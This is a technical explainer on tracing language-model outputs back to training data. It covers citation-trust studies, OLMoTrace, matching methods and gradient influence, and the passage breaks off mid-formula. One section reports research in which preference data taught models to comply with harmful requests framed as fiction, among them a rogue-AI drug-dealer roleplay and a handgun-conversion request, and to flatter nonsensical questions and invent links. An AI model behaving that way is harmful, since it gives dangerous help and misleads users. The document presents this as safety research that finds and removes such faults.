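Matched documents can help readers check a claim only if readers open them. If they don't, a panel of sources might just make an answer look better. Researchers distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is what a person does with the answer. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) describes the results of earlier experiments as mixed: access to sources may help people spot wrong answers, but citations can also raise trust when the support for an answer is weak.

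*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment on how citations affect trust. The researchers recruited 303 people online, and each asked ten questions of their choice. ChatGPT answered in at most three sentences, and the participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The researchers randomly assigned people to see zero, one or five citations. Those shown citations got either the top Google results for the answer or random links from earlier participants' questions.

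| Citations shown | Average trust |
|---|---|
| None | 7.73 |
| One | 8.10 |
| Five | 8.17 |

The difference between no citations and one was statistically significant, but the difference between one and five was not. Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations raised trust, but their estimates make that finding look fragile. After allowing for age, education and similar factors, relevant citations added 0.39 points compared with none, and random ones scored 0.27 points lower than relevant ones. Random citations therefore added only about 0.13 points, which could easily be chance. The analysis also treats about 3,000 ratings as independent, although each person gave around ten of them, so the uncertainty is probably greater than reported.

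Participants checked citations in 193 of the 1,976 answers that had at least one, or just under 10%. Checking meant only holding the mouse over a citation number to see the web address, so participants would presumably have read a cited page even less often.

People had less trust in the answers they checked than in the others. They chose which answers to check and may have picked ones they already doubted, so this doesn't show that checking lowered their trust. Ding and colleagues expected lower trust in checked answers, on the theory that people monitor what they don't trust. They also found no significant fall in trust on later questions after someone checked a random, irrelevant citation.

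A more detailed display might make readers more careful. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) splits a model's answer into individual claims and matches each with claims and evidence in a set of research papers. It also marks unsupported claims and lists relevant points that the answer left out. The researchers compared it with a simpler display that showed the source passage when a reader clicked on a sentence. Both displays showed sources, so the comparison tested the value of the extra detail.

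The participants were 26 scientists and engineers at NASA. Each edited two drafts of about 300 words that a language model had written about four papers on Mars exploration, using one display for each draft. The researchers varied which display came first. They measured trust with a questionnaire and reliance by how much of the draft survived:

$$\text{reliance} = 1 - \frac{\text{edits}(x, y)}{\max(|x|, |y|)}$$

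Here *x* is the model's draft, *y* is the participant's final version, and edits(*x*, *y*) is the fewest words one must add, delete or replace to turn *x* into *y*. The bars mean length in words, not counting very common ones. A participant who changes nothing scores 1.

| Measure | Source passages | PaperTrail | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 | 0.015 |
| Reliance on the draft (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.313 |
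| Confidence in their own edits and text (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 | 0.525 |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 | 0.026 |

PaperTrail made people trust the model less, but they kept about as much of its text. Lack of time is one likely reason. The instructions suggested about 20 minutes per task, the system was slow, and more than half of the participants complained about time. One wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". Participants also found PaperTrail harder to use.

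With so few participants, the study could have missed a moderate change in reliance. Under its measure, someone who checks a draft carefully and finds nothing to fix also scores the same as someone who never looked. Martin-Boyle and colleagues didn't grade the final texts, so nobody knows whether PaperTrail helped people remove more errors.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim and colleagues, 2025), cited by Martin-Boyle and colleagues, found that people were less likely to rely on wrong answers when they had sources they could verify. Explanations from the model made people rely more on both right and wrong answers.

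Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, showed 21 crowd workers pairs of answers in which they had deliberately made one answer worse. The workers chose the answer they trusted more, then chose again after seeing an explanation of where each answer came from or what it left out. They preferred the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons without explanations and in 165 with them, although six workers supplied 180 of the 300 comparisons. Workers also said they ignored sources on matters of opinion.

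The explanations in that study were truthful and varied with the quality of the answer. In the tests of sources, good answers came with supporting passages, while bad ones came with a notice that the answer had no traceable origin. OLMoTrace sets the same quota of highlights for a false biography as for an accurate one of the same length, so it gives no such signal. In this respect it is closer to the citations in Ding and colleagues' experiment, where people saw links whether or not the links were relevant.

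None of these studies used OLMoTrace, and nobody seems to have published a user study of it. Liu and colleagues tested whether its documents were on the right topic, but not whether people judged claims more accurately after seeing them. A direct test would give readers true and false statements from OLMo, show the trace to a random half of the readers, and compare how often each group judged the statements correctly. It should include recombined sentences like the one about Yamasaki, and record which readers opened a document, since those who only look at the highlights may do worse than those who see no trace.

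## Tracing stock phrases and habits to post-training data

Post-training shapes much of how a chat model responds, including its stock phrases, how it describes itself and how readily it refuses requests. Post-training text makes up only about 0.035% of OLMo 2 32B's corpus, but a match there can be better evidence of where a phrase came from than a match on an ordinary web page, so it should be treated separately.

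### What a post-training match adds

If a phrase were equally common in every stage, post-training would contain about one in 2,900 of its occurrences. A much larger share suggests that the phrase belongs to the assistant's manner and not to English in general. One can measure this by comparing how often the phrase occurs per token in each part of the corpus:

$$\text{enrichment} = \frac{c_{\text{post}} / N_{\text{post}}}{c_{\text{rest}} / N_{\text{rest}}}$$

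Here *c* is the number of occurrences and *N* is the number of tokens. A hypothetical phrase that occurs 500 times in the post-training data and 10,000 times in everything else is about 144 times as common per token in the post-training data. Anyone can make this comparison, since an infini-gram index of OLMo's post-training data would be smaller than 10 gigabytes.

A post-training example usually pairs a request with an answer, and developers usually train the model to produce only the answer. If the match is in an answer, the model was trained to write those words when responding to users. This happened at the end of its training, so little came afterwards to displace what it had learned.

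None of this identifies a single example as the source, and the usual checks on match length and number of copies still apply. The data for different training stages also overlaps. According to Ai2's *OLMo 2 32B* (2025), the mid-training mix already contained instruction data, some of it from the Tülu 3 collection used in post-training. In a preference pair, the match may be in the rejected answer, which the model was trained to avoid.

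*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives an example of a stock phrase with no single source. The paper examines 10,000 of Tülu 3's example answers with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. Features for mathematics, lists and LaTeX (a notation for formulas) in the prompts tended to occur with a feature for "hope" in the answers, because answers to maths problems contained the sentence "I hope it is correct". The useful questions are whether the model learned the habit at all and whether a list or a formula is enough to trigger it, not which of those answers taught it the phrase. Answering them requires giving the model different prompts and counting how often the phrase appears.

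### The AIME calculation

The mathematics example in the OLMoTrace paper comes from Problem 4 of the 2024 AIME I exam. A player picks four numbers from 1 to 10, and a lottery then draws four. Matching at least two wins a prize, and matching all four wins the grand prize. The task is to find the probability that a player who has won a prize has won the grand prize.

The line of OLMo's correct answer that Liu and colleagues found in the post-training data is:

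$$\binom{10}{4} = \frac{10!}{4!\,(10-4)!} = 210$$

This is the number of possible draws. To solve the problem, one also has to count the draws that win a prize, by adding up those that match exactly two, three or four of the player's numbers:

$$\binom{4}{2}\binom{6}{2} + \binom{4}{3}\binom{6}{1} + \binom{4}{4} = 90 + 24 + 1 = 115$$

Only one of these draws wins the grand prize, so the probability is

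$$\frac{1/210}{115/210} = \frac{1}{115}$$

The 210 cancels out, so a student could solve the problem without calculating it. The difficult part is seeing that only the prize-winning draws matter and splitting them into cases. The match shows where one line of arithmetic occurs, but that line could appear in the solution to any problem about choosing four things from ten, so the match doesn't explain how OLMo arrived at its method.

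The Decoder's *Everyone can now trace language model outputs back to their training data* reports that the model had memorized the solution, a claim that goes well beyond the evidence. HKUST Library more carefully writes that the expression occurs several times in the training data and that the model could easily have memorized it, which is true of the expression but not of the whole solution.

Searching the training data for the wording of the question could test whether OLMo had seen the problem. Its pretraining text ends in December 2023, shortly before the exam, so any copy should be in data added later. A second test would be to ask OLMo for a number whose worked line is not in the corpus. The number of ways to choose 7 things from 23, which is 245,157, is a reasonable candidate. A correct answer would show that OLMo can do this kind of calculation without a memorized line, though it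 might still have recalled the 210.

### A false cut-off date in OLMo 2

Traces have already helped Ai2 repair its data. Jiacheng Liu told VentureBeat that the team had learned from OLMoTrace that "some of the post-training data was not good". In one case, which HKUST Library reports from Ai2's launch post, OLMo 2 13B gave its knowledge cutoff as August 2023, several months too early, and Ai2 traced the error to post-training data.

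A model can't look up when its training data ends, so it relies on descriptions of itself or other models in that data. According to its release notes for the 32B model, Ai2 removed mentions of a cut-off date that had come from synthetic data generation, in which language models write the training examples. The false date therefore probably came from another model describing itself.

Ai2 removed the affected instructions from the example answers and the affected preferred responses from the preference data. It had less reason to remove rejected responses with the same mistake, since they would tend to teach the model to avoid it. The notes don't mention OLMoTrace, but the repair fits the case HKUST Library describes.

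Exact matching works well for this kind of fault because the false claim contains a fixed date. A trace can find a few examples, and a search for similar wording can then find the rest. Ai2's notes don't report how often the 13B and 32B models gave the wrong date, so the size of the improvement is unknown. Even with those rates, the comparison would be imperfect because the models also differ in size and in other training data.

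### Goodfire's search for unwanted habits

Many habits have no fixed wording. Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally, has used Ai2's preference data to look for the causes of several such habits. Preference training often uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred answer to a prompt more probable relative to the rejected one.

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (early 2026) starts with a fault in OLMo 2 7B. Before DPO, the model refused a request for a message spreading false information about a competitor. After DPO, it tended to comply with such requests if they also set a word limit or another constraint on the answer's form.

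The researchers took 150 such requests and recorded the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, for the old refusal and for the new, harmful answer. The average difference between the two gave them a direction, *v*, that represented the fault. They then scored every preference pair by how closely its own difference pointed the same way:

$$\text{score} = \cos\big(a(\text{preferred}) - a(\text{rejected}),\; v\big)$$

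where *a* is the average activation over a response. All these activations came from the model as it was before DPO. The researchers then changed the data and repeated the DPO training:

| Change to the 378,000 preference pairs | Fall in harmful responses |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs | 63% |
| Swap preferred and rejected in those pairs | 78% |
| Remove the answers of the four worst of 20 source models | 84% |

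Goodfire retrained the model, so this is much better evidence of influence than a text match. But the experiment only shows the effect of the 30,000 pairs as a group, which is 8% of the dataset, and not the effect of any single pair.

Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* (June 2026) looks for faults that nobody has noticed yet. In September, Ai2 described the work as tracing a loss of safety to individual preference examples. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) give the full method in *Anatomy of Post-Training*. They run the preferred and rejected responses through a model before DPO, use a sparse autoencoder to identify the concepts in each, and test which concepts differ significantly between the two groups. Goodfire reports that the resulting predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in what the model then learned.

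Most of the case studies used Dolci, a set of about 260,000 preference pairs used to train Olmo 3. DPO on this data improved general performance but made models more willing to answer harmful requests. In one of the pairs responsible, the prompt describes a fictional world without ethics and asks a rogue AI to find a dealer in an unnamed substance. The preferred response plays along and the rejected one refuses. After training, one model tried to help a supposed novelist describe how a character made a handgun fully automatic, a request it had previously refused.

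Bhalla and colleagues consider four ways to stop a model from learning an unwanted concept:

- Remove the pairs, or just the words, that express it.
- Subtract a score for the concept from the reward used in training.
- Add a prompt during training that asks for the unwanted behaviour. The model can then attribute the behaviour to the prompt, which is absent when people use the model.
- Shift the model's activations towards the concept during training, so that the model has less reason to learn it.

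With the corrected data, the model refused the handgun request again and kept a similar gain in general performance. The fixes only partly worked for two other habits, inventing web links on sensitive topics and praising nonsensical questions about physics. Goodfire also tested the method on a fault with a known cause. It added mentions of goblins to some training responses until about half of the model's answers mentioned them, then used the method to find the cause and remove the effect.

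### Whether exact matching could have found the same examples

Neither Goodfire nor Ai2 reports a comparison with OLMoTrace, but the examples suggest how it would have done:

| Habit | Likely result of a text search |
|---|---|
| Mentioning goblins | Easy to find by searching for the word |
| Writing stories in which a character passes gas in a pond and kills the fish, an actual cluster in Dolci | Easy to find once someone has seen such a story |
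| Praising nonsensical physics questions | Finds the stock praise, along with many harmless examples |
| Inventing web links | Finds real addresses on the same sites at best |
| Complying with harmful requests set in fiction | Mostly misses, because the examples share a situation and few words |

Even where the search would work, as with the fish stories, someone has to suspect the habit before searching for it, and few testers would think to ask for such a story. Goodfire's method found the cluster without anyone specifying what to look for.

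The last row is the most important for safety. The handgun answer and the story about the dealer share almost no distinctive wording. One of the highest-scoring pairs in Goodfire's earlier study consists of a request for a poem mocking a public figure's looks and a false message about a competitor, which have even less in common.

A text search also doesn't show which response the model learned to prefer. In the fish examples, the rejected response is a polite refusal. If a user traced a similar refusal from the finished model, OLMoTrace could highlight one of these pairs, even though training on that pair made refusals less likely.

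Some habits may not come from a small set of training examples that a tracing method could find. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes taking a version of Olmo 3 7B from before post-training and fine-tuning it on a 1% sample of the example answers used in post-training. Many broad habits reappeared even when the examples covered only coding or only reasoning. The post's best guess is that such examples put the model into a general assistant-like mode that includes the other habits. Refusal was the main exception and seemed much easier to filter out, which is consistent with Goodfire's success with harmful requests.

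### AI-like style and shorter matches

The recognisable style of chat models may be another of these general habits. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave models the opening of a human text and compared the models' continuations with the original. They paired each base model with its post-trained version and kept only continuations within 20% of the original's length.

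For each word in a continuation, they found the longest run of words starting there that also occurs in a public corpus of text from before 2023. If the run starting at word *i* has length $\ell_i$, the score for a text of *N* words is the average:

$$\rho = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell_i$$

For scientific abstracts, the results were:

| Author of the continuation | Average longest match |
|---|---|
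| Human | 12.22 words |
| Base model | 8.82 words |
| Post-trained model | 6.25 words |

The order was the same for fiction, opinion pieces, college essays and news.

The human figure is hard to interpret because a few complete copies can raise it a lot. A 200-word abstract that occurs whole in the corpus scores 100.5, even if its style is ordinary. Anand and colleagues did find the largest drop in the genres whose sources overlap most with the corpus. Comparing base models with post-trained models avoids some of this problem, but the base models simply continued the text, while the post-trained models received it as a chat request. This may account for part of the difference between them.

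If the difference is real, a chat model's prose will have shorter matches in human web text than a base model's. The average match for post-trained models is close to the 6.5 to 8 tokens that Barmina and colleagues found for sentences outside the training data, so many of these matches will be too short to identify a source.

Short matches don't mean the phrasing is original, though, because the corpus in this study stands in for general human writing and isn't any model's own training data. A phrase that a chat model uses often could be rare in that corpus and still occur in thousands of post-training answers. Anyone tracing such a phrase should also search the post-training data, where they are more likely to find a set of similar examples than a single source.

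Anand and colleagues also found signs that the style is partly a general setting inside the model. They averaged the difference in activations between each post-trained model and its base model, then removed that direction from the post-trained model's activations as it wrote. In seven of 11 models, the share of texts that the AI detector Pangram flagged fell by at least 73 percentage points. It fell by only about 6 points for Olmo 3 7B Instruct and a Tülu 3 model, both of which have public post-training data. The evidence for this explanation is therefore weakest in the models whose habits outsiders can best trace.

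## What to conclude when no match is found

When infini-gram counts no occurrences of a phrase, this shows only that the exact string is not in the index searched. A single different comma prevents a match, so the source may still be there in a slightly different form. The model may also have learned the phrase from near-copies, which let models complete some sentences even after researchers had deleted every exact copy. A missing highlight in OLMoTrace is even weaker evidence that the text is absent from the training data, because the tool leaves out many of the matches it finds. A report of a failed search should therefore give the exact string and name the index.

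### Testing for a missed source

| Why the search missed the source | How to test for it |
|---|---|
| OLMoTrace found the match but didn't display it | Count the phrase with infini-gram |
| The source is not in the index | Count sentences copied from the dataset itself |
| The source has different capitals or punctuation | Search for a few lower-case words with no punctuation between them |
| The tokens differ at the edge of the phrase | Drop the first and last words, or search by characters with infini-gram mini |
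| The source uses other words | Search for its names and numbers close together, then try an inexact search |
| The source is in another language | Translate the phrase and search for the translation |

Because OLMoTrace favours rare words, a plain sentence such as "He went back to the house and sat down by the door" could appear word for word in the corpus and still not be highlighted. If the panel shows the right phrase but not the right document, searching for that phrase near a second one from the suspected source helps.

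A reader can check an index for gaps by copying a few ordinary sentences from different documents in one of the model's published datasets and counting how often each appears in the index. A count of zero suggests that the document is missing. Finding every sentence is reassuring, but it can't prove that the index is complete. The check is worth repeating for each training stage. A search for a stock phrase should use the index for the model that produced it, because post-training data differs slightly between the three models that OLMoTrace first covered, according to Liu and colleagues.

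Differences in tokens are harder to see. Llama 2's vocabulary splits "chocolate" into three tokens, and the first changes if the word is capitalized or doesn't follow a space. Such a change shortens a match or breaks it in two in a trace, and it can bring the count to zero in a search for a whole phrase. The traced model's vocabulary doesn't matter, because OLMoTrace converts the response to Llama 2's tokens before searching.

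In *SoftMatcha 2*, Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro write 400 short English phrases and searched for them in FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web pages with 1.4 trillion tokens. Infini-gram found nothing for 12.3% of the phrases. An exact search that ignored capitals and treated each word as one unit found nothing for 5.8%, so capitalization and tokenization explain about half of infini-gram's failures.

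When a model's output is a translation of training text, an exact search can find little except names, numbers and formulas. A match for a translated phrase would be informative, but failing to find one would mean very little, because most sentences have several good translations and the source may use any of them.

### Passages from 81 published books

Capitals and punctuation matter most in long passages. In March 2026, *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* reported a search for up to 50 long passages from each of 81 published books in the web text used to train OLMo 2 (3.71 trillion tokens) and Olmo 3 (4.51 trillion). The researchers searched the Olmo 3 text through an infini-gram index that was not on the service's public list in June.

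On average, 61% of a book's passages were absent from both corpora under exact matching. When the researchers ignored capitals and punctuation, only 26% were absent. Infini-gram only finds exact matches, so the researchers appear to have fetched the document with the longest exact match and then compared it with the passage. Readers can do the same by hand.

The corpora therefore contained at least 74% of the passages in some form, and the exact search missed nearly half of those (35 out of 74). Suppose someone thinks a passage has an even chance of being in the corpora, and an exact search then fails. If it fails for 47% of the passages that are present, the chance that this one is there drops only to about a third:

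$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.47}{0.5 \times 0.47 + 0.5 \times 1} \approx 0.32$$

One missed passage, more than 400 words from *The Hunger Games*, appears in full on a website in OLMo 2's data, but with a different style of quotation mark and an extra comma before "best of all". A passage from *Divergent* counted as absent even when punctuation was ignored. A page in Olmo 3's data contains it, but details about the book interrupt the text.

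Longer passages have more places for a difference to occur. If one word in 200 differs from the source in some way, and the differences fall at random, the chance that *n* words match exactly is

$$0.995^{\,n}$$

which is 95% for 10 words, 47% for 150 and 13% for 400. In the book search, about 90% of passages longer than 150 words had no exact match. Without capitals and punctuation, only about 13% of them were still missing. The paper describes the longest passages as "nearly absent from both corpora", which is true only of exact copies.

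The model can introduce small differences too. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo 2 32B on Wikipedia text in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*. They could extract 2.57% of sequences when they allowed small edits and 1.42% when they required exact matches.

OLMoTrace handles such differences better than a search for a whole passage, because it looks for the longest matching pieces. Anyone using infini-gram directly can get much of the same benefit by searching for a long passage one sentence or clause at a time.

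### One renamed variable

A new variable name breaks up a match in code much as a stray comma does in prose. Suppose the corpus contains the first of these lines and the model writes the second:

```
average = sum(price * count for price, count in items)
average = sum(cost * count for cost, count in items)
```

If each word and symbol is one token, the line has 14 tokens. The second line shares only three pieces with the first: `average = sum(`, `* count for` and `, count in items)`. The longest has five tokens, and any of the three could come from many programs. Another program may well contain `for cost, count in items)`, a longer match that would lead to the wrong file.

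Fingerprinting can detect copying from many short matches instead of one long one. Winnowing, a standard method for detecting plagiarised code, removes spaces and comments and cuts the rest into overlapping pieces of five characters. It turns each piece into a number and keeps the smallest number in every run of four. It treats two programs as similar if they share many of these numbers. In the first line above, 23 of the 41 pieces contain no part of the name `price`, so they survive the renaming. A file that shares this many pieces stands out, even if each piece is common.

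*Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* compared OLMoTrace with Winnowing and with HST on a pool of 100,000 code snippets. HST begins with an embedding search, which represents each snippet as a vector (a list of numbers) and finds the 100 snippets with the closest vectors. It then ranks those 100 by their fingerprints. The scores are mean reciprocal ranks out of 100:

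| Length of snippet in tokens | OLMoTrace | Winnowing | HST |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 26.1 | 20.4 | 10.5 |
| 15 | 31.4 | 46.0 | 35.0 |
| 30 | 39.2 | 68.3 | 68.9 |
| 60 | 44.3 | 84.2 | 89.6 |
| 120 | 53.4 | 91.3 | 95.4 |
| 240 | 59.1 | 95.4 | 98.2 |
| 480 | 67.3 | 97.8 | 99.3 |

OLMoTrace leads only on 7-token snippets, where every method does badly. Above 15 tokens, it trails Winnowing alone by nearly as much as it trails HST. The renaming was also mild, since each word of more than three letters that appeared at least three times in a snippet had a one-in-five chance of being replaced with a random string.

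Renaming may not explain the whole gap. The OLMoTrace scores are for renamed code, while the researchers seem to have tested the other methods on a mixture in which half the snippets were unchanged. This difference probably matters little, because HST's average score fell by only 4 points when the researchers raised the chance of renaming from 10% to 60%.

OLMoTrace's rule about line breaks could matter more. If the researchers kept the rule, no match could run past the end of a line, even in unchanged code, and a 30-token snippet covers 3.7 lines on average. Testing OLMoTrace on unchanged code would separate the two effects, but the paper doesn't report such a test.

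### Soft matching with SoftMatcha 2

SoftMatcha 2, the search engine that Yoneda and colleagues built, finds phrases that resemble the query word by word. It gives each word a vector, chosen so that words that occur in similar contexts have similar vectors. A search for "olympics gold medal" then takes three steps:

1. List the words whose vectors are close to that of "olympics", such as "olympic", and keep those that occur in the corpus.
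2. Extend each one with words close to "gold", and keep the two-word phrases that occur in the corpus.
3. Extend those with words close to "medal", and again keep the phrases that occur.

Checking the corpus at every step keeps the list of candidate phrases short. In a test on 8.6 billion tokens, a typical five-word query had about 75,000 phrases similar enough to consider, but only about 49 of them occurred in the corpus.

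Yoneda and colleagues score a phrase by comparing each word with its counterpart in the query. If $c_i$ is the similarity of the *i*-th pair of words, where 1 means the same word, the similarity of the phrases is

$$1 - \log_{\beta}\left(1 + \sum_i \left(\beta^{\,1-c_i} - 1\right)\right), \qquad \beta = 10{,}000$$

A match's score stays close to the similarity of its least similar word pair, and other differences lower it slightly. "Gold" and "bronze" have a similarity of 0.63, and "medal" and "medals" 0.85, so "bronze medals" scores 0.62 as a match for "gold medal". SoftMatcha 2 also multiplies the score by a factor below 1 for each extra or missing word. The factor is close to 1 for words like "the" and smaller for more informative words.

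On FineWeb-Edu's 1.4 trillion tokens, half of the searches took less than 90 milliseconds and 95% took less than 278 milliseconds. Of the 400 test phrases, 2.3% had no match. A query can have at most 12 tokens, so a longer passage has to be searched in pieces. The index takes up 21.6 terabytes, including the text. An index of OLMo 2's training data would need around 55 terabytes if index size grows in proportion to the text.

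The drawback is that many matches have a different meaning. For "olympics gold medalist", the result "olympics silver medalist" scores 84.8%, higher than the spelling variant "olympic gold medallist" at 82.0%. In French, "I eat meat" matches a phrase meaning "does not eat meat", and in German, "I love books" matches "I hate books". Opposites occur in much the same contexts, so their vectors are close.

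Yoneda and colleagues measured false matches by searching for leaked test questions. They checked 2,564 questions from seven standard language model tests against FineWeb-Edu. Exact matching flagged 338, and soft matching flagged another 36, which the researchers read one by one:

- 18 were the same question with small changes, such as an added comma.
- 11 used the same template with different details. One question asks how often the digit 8 appears in the numbers from 1 to 1,000, and the match asks about the digit 9 and the numbers from 1 to 500.
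- 7 were false matches.

The researchers count the first two groups as successes, which gives 29 out of 36. That is reasonable for someone worried about leaks, since a model can learn the method from a question with different numbers. Someone tracing a particular statement would count only the 18 as successes.

Soft matching also misses some simple equivalents. It compares single words, so it can't match "U.S." with "United States". It doesn't find translations either, because each index covers one language and has its own word vectors.

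On more heavily rewritten text, BM25, an ordinary keyword search, did almost as well as SoftMatcha 2. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rewrite 400 sentences in new words, then searched 10,000 documents for the source of each. SoftMatcha 2 ranked the true source first for 84.3% of the sentences and BM25 for 82.8%, a difference of about six sentences that could easily be chance.

Exact matching still reached 65.5%, because the researchers split each sentence into four-word pieces and many rewrites left some pieces intact. This would work far less well on OLMo's 3.2 billion documents, where a four-word piece could match thousands of documents.

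### Choosing an inexact method

| Method | What it recovers | What it wrongly admits |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization (ignoring capitals and punctuation) | Copies with different quotation marks, commas or capitals | Pairs such as "Polish" and "polish", or "1.5" and "15" |
| Fingerprints | Copies with scattered edits, such as renamed variables | Documents that share standard passages or common code |
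| Soft matching | Synonyms, spelling variants, and added or missing small words | Opposites, and the same sentence with another name or number |
| Embedding search | Rewritten passages, and translations if the model behind it covers both languages | Passages on the same subject with a different origin |

Normalization is the safest first step because its mistakes are rare and easy to spot. It can't match a passage in which even one word has changed, but fingerprints can if enough of the original text survives around the changes. The search time of winnowing, a fingerprinting method, grows in proportion to the number of documents, so on a large corpus it needs a faster method to pick candidates first.

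Embedding search is fast enough for that job but works poorly on short text. In the code experiment, embedding search alone scored 5.5 out of 100 on 7-token snippets and 98.8 on 480-token ones. Across all lengths, its first 100 results included the true source in 79.4% of tests, so about a fifth of the sources never reached the fingerprint stage. The researchers trained their embedding model for this task, and a general-purpose one might do worse.

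An embedding search always returns its nearest results, even if the corpus contains no source. The researchers asked a language model to rate how similar HST's wrong results were to the query, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average rating was 1.4 for 7-token queries and 2.6 for 480-token queries. Wrong results thus look more convincing for long passages, where the method is otherwise most reliable.

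The choice of method also depends on what the reader wants to know. A reader checking a fact can use soft matching or an embedding search and then read the results, because a document can support a claim without using the same words. Normalization or fingerprints are more useful for tracing the origin of a phrase because they require documents to share text, and a document that shares only the meaning is weak evidence of origin.

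## How gradient-based attribution estimates influence

Gradient-based attribution estimates a document's influence from the finished model, because retraining a large model without each document in turn would take too much computation. It calculates how training on the document would change the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and which parameter changes would make an answer more likely, then measures how closely the two sets of changes match.

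### Why the product of two gradients predicts an effect

If one parameter goes up slightly, the probability that the model gives to a text rises or falls a little. The gradient of the text is the list of these effects, with one entry per parameter:

$$g(z) = \left(\frac{\partial \log p(z)}{\partial \theta_1},\; \frac{\partial \log p(z)}{\partial \theta_2},\; \dots\right)$$

A positive entry means that raising the parameter makes text *z* more likely, and a negative entry means that lowering it does. The gradient is therefore a direction in which to move all the parameters at once. In its simplest form, training on *z* takes a small step in that direction:

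$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \eta\, g(z)$$

The learning rate, *η*, sets the size of the step.

The same step also changes the probability of an answer *q*. For a small step, the change is each parameter's movement times that parameter's effect on *q*, added up:

$$\log p_{\text{new}}(q) - \log p(q) \;\approx\; \sum_i g_i(q) \times \eta\, g_i(z) \;=\; \eta\; g(q) \cdot g(z)$$

The sum is called a dot product. If it is positive, training on the document makes the answer more likely, and if it is negative, less likely. Papers usually use the gradient of the loss, which is minus the log probability. This flips the sign of both gradients and leaves their dot product unchanged.

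Suppose a model has two parameters, and the gradients are (1, 1) for an answer, (4, 1) for document A and (1, 3) for document B. With a learning rate of 0.01, a step on A raises the first parameter by 0.04 and the second by 0.01, so the log probability of the answer rises by 0.05. A step on B raises it by 0.01 + 0.03 = 0.04. By this measure, A has slightly more influence.

Training takes many steps, and the gradients change between them. An early method called TracIn therefore adds up the gradient products at several saved versions of the model, weighted by the learning rate at each, as *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) explains. Many later methods reduce computation by using only the final model.

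### What the inverse Hessian corrects for

The dot product predicts the effect of one extra training step on one document. In a full training run, the other documents affect the parameters too. Suppose training has reached a point where the documents' gradients cancel out, so the parameters have stopped moving. If document *z* then gets a little extra weight, *ε*, the parameters start to move in the direction *g*(*z*), but the further they go, the more strongly the other documents' gradients pull them back.

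The Hessian, *H*, describes how quickly that pull grows. It is a table of the second derivatives of the training loss, with one row and one column per parameter. The parameters settle where the two forces balance:

$$H\,\Delta\theta = \varepsilon\, g(z), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta\theta = \varepsilon\, H^{-1} g(z)$$

Multiplying this movement by the answer's gradient gives the change in the answer's log probability:

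$$\Delta \log p(q) \;\approx\; \varepsilon\; g(q)^{\top} H^{-1} g(z)$$

This is the influence-function formula, which *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) uses as the starting point for a faster method. Removing a document lowers its weight by 1, so setting *ε* to −1 estimates the effect of leaving it out.

In the two-parameter example, suppose the rest of the data resists changes to the first parameter ten times as strongly as changes to the second, so that *H* has 10 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If A gets an extra weight of 0.01, the first parameter moves until ten times its movement equals 0.04, so it moves by 0.004. The second moves by 0.01, and the answer's log probability rises by 0.014. For B, the movements are 0.001 and 0.03, and the rise is 0.031. B now has more than twice the influence of A because it acts mainly on the second parameter, which the other documents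 constrain less.

Large models break the assumptions behind the formula. Their training usually stops before the gradients cancel, and the Hessian itself changes as the parameters move. It is also far too large to compute, since a model with 8 billion parameters has a Hessian with 64 billion billion entries. Li and colleagues, like most others, replace it with an approximation built from the training gradients:

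$$H \approx G^{\top} G + \lambda I$$

Each row of *G* is the gradient of one training example, and *λI* adds a small constant to the diagonal so that the matrix has a stable inverse. Under this approximation, a direction has high curvature if many training examples have large gradients along it.

### TrackStar, step by step

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues at Google DeepMind made gradient-based attribution practical for a whole pretraining corpus in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024). They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on C4, a public collection of web text with 365 million passages and 160 billion tokens. Their method, TrackStar, scores every passage against a query. Earlier studies of models with billions of parameters had scored only a small part of their pretraining corpora.

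At two bytes per entry, one gradient of this model takes 16 gigabytes, and gradients for all of C4 would take nearly 6 million terabytes. TrackStar therefore stores a short version of each gradient, which it computes as follows:

1. It computes the loss gradient of the text. For a training passage, this covers every token. For a query such as "Carleton College is located in the following country: USA", it covers only the answer, "USA", given the words before it.
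2. It divides each entry by the square root of that parameter's second moment, which is the average of its squared gradient. The optimizer, the program that adjusts the parameters during training, already keeps an estimate of these averages. If one parameter's gradients are typically around 10 and another's around 0.1, both end up around 1, so the first no longer dominates the dot product. This amounts to a rough Hessian correction that treats every parameter separately.
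3. It reduces the gradient to 65,536 numbers by random projection. Each new number is a random mixture of many old ones, and because every text gets the same mixtures, the dot products stay roughly the same. TrackStar splits the model into 16 blocks and multiplies each block's gradient by a random matrix on either side, which leaves 64 × 64 = 4,096 numbers per block.
4. It multiplies the result by $R^{-1/2}$, where *R* is an approximate Hessian for the shortened gradients. Applying half the correction to the passage and half to the query gives the full correction, $R^{-1}$, in their product.
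5. It scales the result to a length of 1.
6. It takes the dot product of the passage's numbers with the query's. The highest-scoring passages are the query's proponents.

In symbols, with *V* for the second moments and *P* for the projection,

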